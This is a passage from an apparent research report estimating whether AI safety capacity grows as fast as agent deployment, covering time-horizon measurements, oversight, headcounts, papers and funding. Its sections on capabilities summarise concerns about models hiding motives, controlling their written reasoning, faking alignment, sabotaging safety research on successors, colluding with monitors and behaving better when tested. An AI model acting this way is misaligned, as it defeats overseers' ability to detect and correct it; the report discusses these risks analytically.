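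If every human time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would not change. Witkin doubts that the error is uniform, because expertise may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. The true trend would then be shallower. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, because METR had not released the data. If they did, the error would vary with task length and could change the doubling time.

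Some of the tasks are also public, so models may have seen them in training. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without those tasks, most changed by only 5 to 10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from a few research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the drop more likely occurred because a few tasks can greatly affect the estimate.

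The error range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and there was little evidence of where its limit lay. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that a difference of one task could have moved the estimate to around eight or 20 hours. METR had already tried to address this problem in January by increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks help, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and METR would have to find someone willing to spend a month on it.

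METR also found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times may have inflated the horizons by a similar amount. At the current pace of growth, a 35% reduction would set the trend back by only a little over two months. The choice of tasks matters more, and METR considers it the main source of uncertainty.

Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than half-hour tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes progress between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and o1, at about 40, look faster than it was. It does not account for the recent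 pace, because today's models are well past that range.

### Working alone and being left alone

Time horizons look much shorter in real work. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The tasks they can complete half the time are therefore a few hours long at most, well below 27 hours. Different ways of timing people could account for much of this gap. If an experienced insider is 5 to 18 times faster than a contractor, as in METR's comparison on only a few problems in its own code, a task that takes the contractor 27 hours would take the insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

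Results also vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index, on work its staff actually do. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

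Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a stronger conclusion from the companies' internal data. For an 80% success rate, Naam extrapolates a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. This is 133 times the estimate from OpenAI's own work, which implies an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours is not a METR measurement, because Naam derived it by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons. When the comparison uses the same models on both sides, the ratio falls to 33, so the exact multiple is doubtful. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated, which is a better reason for caution about applying a 3.6-month doubling time to everyday work.

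Even a correct time horizon would not measure how closely people supervise agents. One company may require a highly capable model to ask permission before every command, while another lets a weaker model work overnight with full access to company files.

The Codex data suggest that people are delegating more. In 2026, the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Since the number of users also grew about fivefold, the number of people making such requests may have risen around fiftyfold. Someone managing three agents at once would struggle to read every step each one takes. About a quarter of users also use "skills", reusable instructions for complex workflows, so they don't have to guide the agent through the same steps each time.

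This is still indirect evidence. A request for eight hours' worth of work does not mean the agent works unsupervised for eight hours, because it may finish in two and the user may check on it every few minutes. But speed itself reduces supervision, because an agent that works four times as fast as a person does four times as much between checks, even if the user checks just as often.

OpenAI seems to have moved from supervising each step of its AI systems' work to setting goals and checking results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, judge the results, and decide whether to release a system.

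### Use inside AI companies

The work of these agents counts as deployment even though no customer is involved, because an agent that changes code or starts an experiment affects real systems. Internal use can be riskier than public use, because staff often get the newest models first and may give them access to the company's research and computing power. An undetected fault could also affect the next model if agents help build it.

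Counts of customers and sales leave out OpenAI's internal use of AI, which is already extensive. Almost all its staff use Codex, and its researchers often run several sessions at once. The heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

OpenAI has published more than most companies about its internal operations. Its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how much its staff use agents, what this costs relative to human labour, how much code they change and how many experiments they run. Google has begun to release similar data, according to Naam.

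Far less is public about Anthropic. METR had unusually broad access to study how much AI is speeding up research there, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible. Publishing such details might indeed speed up capability research elsewhere, but the redactions leave outsiders with METR's overall conclusions and no way to calculate how fast internal use is growing.

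## Whether safety work must grow as fast as deployment

Comparing growth rates tells us little unless we know how much extra safety work each extra deployment creates. In the condition for keeping pace, the exponent a stands for that link. If each system can also become harder to check, the condition needs another term:

growth in required work = a × growth in number of systems + growth in difficulty per system

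Two hypothetical cases show why the terms need separate treatment. In the first, a chatbot doubles its users in a year while the model behind it stays the same, so the company is running more copies of a system it has already tested. In the second, a company releases an agent that can work for a week without a human check, whereas its predecessor needed one every hour. This company may have no more customers than before, but its safety staff face a harder job.

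### A chatbot with twice as many users

Every copy of the chatbot has the same weights, so evaluators don't need to repeat their tests for the new users, and engineers who train out a bad behavior remove it from every copy. For this kind of work, a is close to 0. Researchers can also reuse many of their tests and training methods on the next model.

Safeguards that examine every conversation are different, because the compute they need rises with use. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published by Anthropic in 2026, reports that the original classifiers for dangerous requests added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and that their replacement adds about 1%. The saving comes mainly from checking the model's internal activity in every conversation, which takes little compute, and sending only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more. The compute required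 is still proportional to use, so a is 1, but use could grow nearly 24-fold before the new classifiers needed as much in total as the old ones did. If use tripled every year, that would take almost three years.

Doubling the users also gives rare failures twice as many chances to happen. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a service that handles a million queries has a 63% chance of at least one dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models handle billions a day.

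Their solution is to get more information out of a small test. Instead of recording whether one answer to each query was harmful, they estimate the probability p that the query produces a harmful answer. Q(n) is the value of p that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, so it indicates how risky the worst of n queries is likely to be. For large n, they find that roughly:

−log Q(n) = k / n^c

Here k and c are constants they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks and Q(n) rises towards 1. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

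Evaluators may therefore be able to assess a service a hundred times larger without a test a hundred times larger. But the method depends on test queries resembling real ones, and new users may ask for different things. Jones and colleagues tried it on models from 2024, mostly with questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, so it may work less well for agents.

A forecast doesn't make the chatbot safer, and how much safer it needs to be depends on the standard people apply. US aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That standard limits the rate of failure, so it doesn't become stricter when use doubles. If people will accept only a fixed number of failures a year, the rate has to halve each time use doubles. Limiting the rate seems reasonable when the failure is giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, but the total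 matters more when the failure is helping someone make a biological weapon, because one could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

More users also help, because they find faults that testers miss. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, cite Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers evidently had not expected. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Once users had exposed these problems, the developers could fix each one for everyone at once.

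This works best for faults that users can see. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool from the health software company Epic meant to detect sepsis. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. A single doctor using the tool would have struggled to notice how poorly it performed, because that requires comparing many predictions with what happened to the patients.

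### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly that deployment will not outpace safety in the most dangerous uses. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. They looked at about 50 cases where organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Safety is a major reason, because it is hard to anticipate everything that could go wrong with a more complex model. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further checks.

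Companies can also lose business by being careless. The self-driving car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It then lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor see as a large part of why it fell behind. If they are right about such uses, a shortage of safety work would delay deployment before it caused many accidents.

Slow adoption does not always reflect caution, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that many promising AI projects never get beyond a pilot. Several of the obstacles it lists, such as old computer systems and staff turnover, have little to do with safety. A company could overcome these obstacles and deploy an AI system that was no safer than before.

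The argument also applies to some kinds of deployment much better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Since then, use of agents such as OpenAI's Codex has grown rapidly. Unlike medical devices and driverless taxis, most software development needs no such licence, and AI companies can give their own staff a new model before it goes on sale. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's impact.

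Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. Competition might be so intense that companies deploy AI without adequate control, or a company might be so large that its failure does enormous damage before the market can punish it. Their analysis excludes military AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety work to grow. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers came to monitor machines. Oversight would then grow roughly in step with deployment, but the organisations that use AI would supply most of the labour, so a count of safety researchers would miss nearly all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because people tend to start approving actions without checking them. They favour audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which need less human time per action.

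### How the cost of safety changes as AI improves

Researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe the "safety tax". In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) defines it as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment and asks how that ratio changes as a technology becomes more powerful.

Some problems stay solved. Builders who learned to use fire-resistant materials, for example, could use them in much larger buildings too. Computer security, by contrast, is never finished, because each new kind of system gives attackers new ways in. Many problems fall between these extremes. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals but add a little extra data to every message. The overhead of one AI safeguard, Anthropic's classifiers, has fallen, at least until attackers find a new way around it.

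The safety tax may be low in the long run but rise steeply first. Cotton-Barratt expects it to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and gives three reasons in a second essay, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024). Systems only about as capable as people have limited ways to cause a global catastrophe. By the time far more capable systems arrive, people and AI will have had a lot of practice controlling powerful systems. In between, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research.

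How much competitors would need to coordinate depends on the height of the peak. If safety never costs more than 0.1% of what companies spend on capability, they should be able to afford it without much coordination. If it costs a thousand times as much, they would have to agree to stop almost everything else. Cotton-Barratt's curves illustrate these possibilities but contain no measurements, so a developer cannot use them to tell which one to expect.

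The argument is reassuring for the chatbot because its capability is fixed, which gives engineers time to provide the same protection with fewer resources. The developer of the week-long agent moves to a new point on the curve, where protection could require far more resources.

### An agent that works alone for a week

Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 actions. If a person checks it every 50 actions, the chance of at least one serious mistake between checks is about 5%. If it works unchecked for a week and takes 5,000 actions, the chance is over 99%. To keep the chance at 5%, a company would have to make serious mistakes a hundred times rarer, even if it still had only one agent and no new customers.

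Recent models have not improved nearly that fast on most measures of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each model on each task five times to see whether it succeeded or failed consistently. They also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults, and asked each model how confident it was in its result.

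Overall reliability rose only slightly in two years, while accuracy rose much more. Models often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. But recent models were better at judging their chances of success and broke fewer of the rules set for them. The tests covered only 165 assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, and did not include the models released this autumn. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that more autonomous agents should meet higher reliability requirements. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be a useful assistant if somebody checks its work, but may be unacceptable if it works unchecked.

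A more capable model may also defeat the methods that kept earlier ones safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, describes current models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He expects developers to cope with faults they can detect in a model's behaviour. So far, people have been able to judge whether a model acted acceptably by reading a record of what it did. Misaligned models have also been poor at hiding their motives, and often state them in their written reasoning.

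Hubinger doubts that this will last, and the skill of Mythos 5.1 at controlling its written reasoning suggests that it may already be changing.

Hubinger had set out three ways in which training could go catastrophically wrong in early 2024, and returned to them in the essay:

- Pretraining alone might produce a misaligned model. Hubinger originally gave this a 5 to 10% chance of being catastrophic and has since lowered it to 1 to 5%.
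- Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. The estimate for this was 10 to 15%. Developers have already met mild versions, which were easy to spot.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward a model for gathering resources and power. It could then develop goals of its own and pretend to be aligned in order to protect them. Hubinger gave this 20 to 25% and still considers it the most worrying.

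These percentages are personal judgements. Hubinger thought developers had hardly encountered the last danger because they had done little training of that kind. Teaching a model to work alone for a week would be a step towards it, whereas adding users to a chatbot would not.

Nate Soares, a researcher much more pessimistic about alignment, makes a related argument in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects capabilities to generalise better than alignment. A model might learn to do things far outside its training, in physics or bioengineering for example, while the good behaviour it learned does not extend that far. A safety method's past success would then be a poor guide to whether it will work on the next model.

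Others think developers can adapt as they go. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 believing that current methods will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can learn from repeated alignment failures, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge, because no single new model will be powerful enough to take over. An aligned model can also help monitor and train an only slightly more capable successor. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise expects safeguards to develop along with the models, but Transformer quotes Leike as saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

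Hubinger replied in the comments on the essay that a misaligned model could do lasting harm without taking over. It could sabotage the safety research on its successor and leave the successor aligned with the wrong goals. Hubinger also argued that the gap between one model and the next keeps growing because progress is exponential.

Another commenter, who had worked on Epoch AI's capabilities index, objected that this depends on the unit. Going from a 16-hour to a 32-hour time horizon is 16 times as large a step as going from one hour to two if measured in hours, but the same size if measured in doublings. The index itself has risen roughly in a straight line. Hubinger conceded that the measurement is tricky but pointed out that AI revenue is growing exponentially too. Neither had evidence of which unit tracks the difficulty of oversight. Hours matter at least for reviewing the week-long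 agent's work, because someone has to read through a week of its actions.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, takes a position between these two. Barak's essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) uses graphs drawn from intuition to compare how fast capability and safety are improving. Barak argues that models have, by several measures, become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Cheating on tasks, dishonesty and vulnerability to attack remain unsolved.

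Alignment can improve and still fall behind. Suppose that every tenfold rise in capability requires serious errors to become ten times rarer, but developers manage only a threefold reduction each time. After two such rises, errors are nine times rarer but need to be a hundred times rarer. Barak does not quantify how much safer each step needs to be.

Barak argues that alignment kept improving after models outgrew reliable human supervision because developers can use models to monitor other models. This depends on the monitors not colluding with the models they monitor. Barak sees no significant sign of collusion so far, but warns that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard. Hubinger's concern about hidden misalignment also applies, since a model that recognises a test can look better aligned than it is.

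Barak also wants safety research to cover systems made up of very many agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so checking every pair would take about 110 times as much work with ten times as many agents. But most agents never interact, and their owners can limit which other systems they can reach. General limits also help. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, US markets adopted circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, whichever programs are responsible. Doubling the chatbot's users adds few such interactions because its conversations are mostly separate, but a week-long agent that hires and instructs other agents could add a great many.

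### Research that has to happen in order

All of this treats safety work as a quantity that more people can supply. Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* that some of it has to happen in sequence, because researchers need the right concepts before they can ask the next question. In a simplified model:

time needed = years of sequential work + researcher-years of divisible work / number of researchers

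If a problem needs two years of sequential work and 100 researcher-years of divisible work, 100 researchers finish in three years and 1,000 finish in a little over two. A tenfold increase in safety capacity therefore saves only about 11 months.

Soares gives an example where alignment needs 25 years of sequential work and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away. Research that brought AGI two years closer would then be fatal, even if it also completed 900 years' worth of safety work that could be divided among researchers. The case for slowing capability research rests partly on this argument.

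How much of the work must be done sequentially is uncertain. Soares thinks large teams can share the work of observing existing models, but that theories of how minds pursue goals take much longer to develop. The main evidence for this view is an analogy with mathematics and physics, where new concepts have sometimes come only with a new generation of researchers. Extra researchers can still try several approaches at once, which improves the odds that one is right. AI might also shorten the sequential part if it can do the thinking faster.

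Some experimental work also has to be done in sequence, though. Barak, who shares few of Soares's views on theory, expects progress on alignment to take repeated rounds of experiments. The chatbot's developers can run as many rounds as they like, since the model isn't changing, but one full-length trial of the week-long agent takes a week. Evaluators can run a thousand trials at once, but they can't test a repair until engineers have found the fault and fixed it. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release, which would be enough for two such trials in a row but not for any repairs between them.

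## How many people work on AI safety, and what they publish

The condition for keeping pace and Soares's argument about sequential work both depend on how many people do safety research. Nobody keeps an official count, and the main estimates come from two online analyses by the same author. The later one, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), up from about 400 in 2022. One FTE is the work of one full-time person, or the equivalent in part-time work.

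About 600 of the 1,100 people did technical work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation, up from 300 in 2022. The other 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. The technical figure is the better measure of research capacity because policy staff rarely find or fix faults in a model, though they can change what companies are required to do.

### Counting organisation by organisation

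The author listed 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones, then estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. Each final number was "an intuitive guess". The largest technical entries were the UK AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. Google DeepMind had 30 and OpenAI 15. Organisations founded since the start of 2023 had 243 of the 604 technical FTEs in 2025, or 40%.

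Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. But someone at a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 full-time-equivalent staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

The larger problem is that the method counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. It leaves out many university researchers, including those who divide their time between safety and other work on language models, as well as engineers who build safeguards on product teams and several Chinese groups. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years keep rising, which could mean that the author keeps finding people who were already in the field. If so, the reader calculated, the true number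 could be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the rise.

That change also affects the growth rate. The 2022 analysis assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line to its current size, and found that technical staff were increasing by 28% a year. The 2025 analysis assumed that each had always been its current size, so it counted Google DeepMind as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the headcounts for early years and makes growth look slower. Applying the same assumption to the 2025 list gives 386 technical FTEs for 2022 instead of 300.

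| Group and method | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, 2022 count against 2025 count | 26% | 3 years |
| Technical, curve fitted to 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Technical, 2025 list used for both years | 16% | 4.6 years |
| Non-technical, 2022 count against 2025 count | 71% | 1.3 years |
| Non-technical, trend fitted to 2010–2025 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Everyone, 2022 count against 2025 count | 40% | 2.1 years |

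In the earlier worked example with a = 0.3, growth from 400 to 1,100 was just enough to keep pace. All the technical growth rates are lower than that. If only technical staff count, and their number doubles every three years, output per person also has to rise by about 10% a year to keep pace.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. If the number of technical staff has kept growing by 21 to 26% a year, the same method would now give about 770 to 800.

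### Safety teams inside the companies

A newer estimate covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Roughly 373 of their more than 11,000 staff, or 3.4%, work on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of a March column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*.

The 2025 list has only 105 people at the first three of those companies, including 20 in governance. Hiring over the following six months could explain some of the difference, but the definition of a safety job probably explains more. The digest cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI, compared with 25 on the 2025 list, and two or three at xAI. Olson's definition isn't public, and as Mentat points out, alignment research, policy work and handling abuse by users are different jobs.

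Reorganisations make these teams even harder to count. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI merged its safety and research divisions and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to a new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now handle these subjects. The amount of work may not have changed, but outsiders can no longer measure it by counting the people in one team.

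Other departures have attracted attention without changing the totals much. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three replied that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If they are right, the main harm will be that remaining staff notice problems and don't report them, which no headcount would show. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards.

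### Capability researchers

Estimates of the number of capability researchers are even rougher. One from 2022 was more than 100,000, but the person who compiled the safety headcounts thought that far fewer people were advancing the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US job postings for AI developers between January 2010 and February 2026. That is a count of postings rather than people, and many of these jobs involve adapting existing models for ordinary businesses.

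Company growth gives a better idea of the trend. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, doubling about every 14 months, although the total includes sales staff and lawyers. One reader of the 2025 headcount estimated that capability research as a whole was growing by 30 to 40% a year. Both growth rates are rough, but they are higher than any of those for technical safety staff.

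Headcounts are also an increasingly poor measure of research capacity, because much of the work no longer depends on the number of people. By August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

### Training programmes and the shortage of mentors

Many newcomers enter the field through fellowships, short programmes where they do a research project under a mentor. Technical fellowships will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce in the 2025 count. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety.

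If 80% of this year's graduates did the same, the field would gain at least 1,600 people in a year. That is unlikely, because MATS is unusually prestigious and there are not enough jobs. Organisations lack senior researchers to supervise juniors, and each can take on only a few before the quality of supervision drops. Employers therefore look for people who can already work independently. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications for short-term research jobs in the field.

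Agents may make this worse by doing work that would otherwise go to beginners. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic hired for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its agents took on more hours. More fellowships would therefore add little capacity unless the field also finds more mentors, and today's juniors need jobs to become mentors later.

### Three counts of safety papers

The university researchers whom the headcounts leave out can be counted through their papers. One project covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to sort each paper, by title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

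| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers doubled about every 11 months between 2019 and 2025, partly because the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers overall in 2025 as in 2019. Safety papers' share of accepted papers doubled more slowly, about every 17 months, and its growth has slowed since 2024. The share rose 2.7-fold in 2024, 1.5-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026. The conferences accepted about 300 other papers for every safety paper in 2019, and 11 in 2026.

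Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers increased more than 15-fold while the estimated technical workforce only doubled. Papers grew faster because most of the new ones came from people outside safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, although the search probably missed about 10% of such links. About 85% of the growth between 2019 and 2026 therefore came from outside these groups.

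This suggests many more people contribute to safety research than the headcounts include. But some may have written only one paper on a popular topic, and some of the papers may have little to do with the most serious risks. The classifier also relied on titles and abstracts, so researchers could have raised the count by describing familiar work in safety terms.

Two other counts give very different growth rates. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including three on ethics. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers from the same three machine-learning conferences and several on language processing.

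| Count | Period | Share of papers | Doubling time of share | Doubling time of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2025 | 0.3% to 6.1% | 17 months | 11 months |
| Silva | 2020–2025 | 0.5% to 6.4% | 16 months | 11 months |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | 2022–2025 | About 9% to 12% | About 7 years | About 21 months |

The studies' different definitions of safety explain the gap much better than the different periods they cover. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose more than sixfold by Silva's definition, while Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword count rose by only a third. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for words such as "risk" and "harm", and for terms related to toxicity, fairness and factual accuracy. Researchers were already publishing hundreds of papers a year on these subjects in 2022, so the share started high and had less room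 to multiply. Silva counted only work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, which was still a small field in 2020.

Silva also measured the effect of the definition of safety. An earlier study by Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition that included robustness and uncertainty. Of 1,882 papers they had classed as safety, only 27% were classed that way in Silva's screening, while 31% were classed as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

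Silva's count closely matches the one for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but the match is only limited confirmation. Both counts use nearly the same four classes and DeepSeek models, so they could share the same mistakes. Silva did check the labels with a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding whether to keep them as safety or ethics research, but on only 85% when deciding whether safety or ethics was an important goal of the paper. Much of that 85% agreement could have occurred by chance.

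Both *Whose Safety?* and *Brainrot* argue that the field neglects serious harms. None of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva identified named Black communities, and only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups. These figures are low partly because the definition of safety assigns most work on social bias to ethics. Chalkidis and Søgaard used a much broader definition and still found only ten papers on mental health and the effects of AI on thinking among about 18,000 published in 2025. Safety research can therefore grow quickly while hardly covering some effects of the systems people use every day.

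### What the papers are about

Of the 2,328 safety papers in the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS count, 657 are mainly about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another 457 are mainly on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and 286 on red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). These four topics make up 73% of the total.

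Far fewer papers cover the topics closest to deployment decisions. There are 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring, and nine on control, which aims to prevent harm even if a model is misaligned.

The subject totals are less reliable than the overall count. Silva's count, which covers more conferences but leaves out 2026, includes only 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and 18 on monitoring. But interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training also dominate Silva's count, with 72% of the papers.

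Conference papers also undercount work on testing and monitoring. Evaluators and companies publish much of it in system cards, reports and blog posts, and a company may keep its best monitoring methods secret so that attackers cannot study them. The small numbers show that little of this work goes through academic peer review, but they don't prove that few people do it. They also show that universities, which probably account for most of the growth in papers, have mostly expanded other topics.

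The topics of safety papers have changed as companies have released more chatbots. Silva found that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Academics are thus responding to deployment, at least in what they choose to study.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

A paper can report a better score on a safety benchmark without making AI any safer than it would have been anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues examined this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title means presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

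They first gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on its results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They weighted the tests using the first principal component, the combination of results that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. If the correlation is close to 1, more capable models almost always get better safety scores, so a developer could probably raise the safety score just by making a more capable model.

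Capability correlated strongly with better scores on many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It had little correlation with scores on some tests of social bias. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

A strong correlation between capability and safety scores makes the contribution of safety research hard to see. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a safety test where its predecessor scored 60, and its greater capability alone would predict 78. Safety researchers can claim credit for at most two of the 20 points. Improvements that come from greater capability are still valuable, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users.

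Silva excluded general reliability improvements from the safety count partly because of this criticism. However, 94% of the remaining safety papers use automated metrics, and Silva did not test how many of those metrics simply track capability.

More recent results suggest that some important properties do not improve automatically. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, agents' reliability lagged behind their accuracy, and models' written reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. Progress on either problem would be better evidence that safety research is making a difference than a higher score on TruthfulQA.

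Benchmarks can also miss faults that appear only in use, as happened with Epic's sepsis tool. Academic safety researchers rarely look for such faults. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count, fewer than 20 used evidence from deployed systems and fewer than 10 audited a system.

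## Money and computing power for safety

The number of technical safety researchers has been growing by at most about a quarter a year, but the money available to pay them is growing much faster. The money comes from philanthropists, governments and AI companies. Of these, the companies disclose the least about their spending.

### Philanthropy

Manifund, a platform where donors support small projects, lists 13 philanthropic funders of AI safety in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It updated the list on 1 November.

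| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Budget for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target, since removed from its website |
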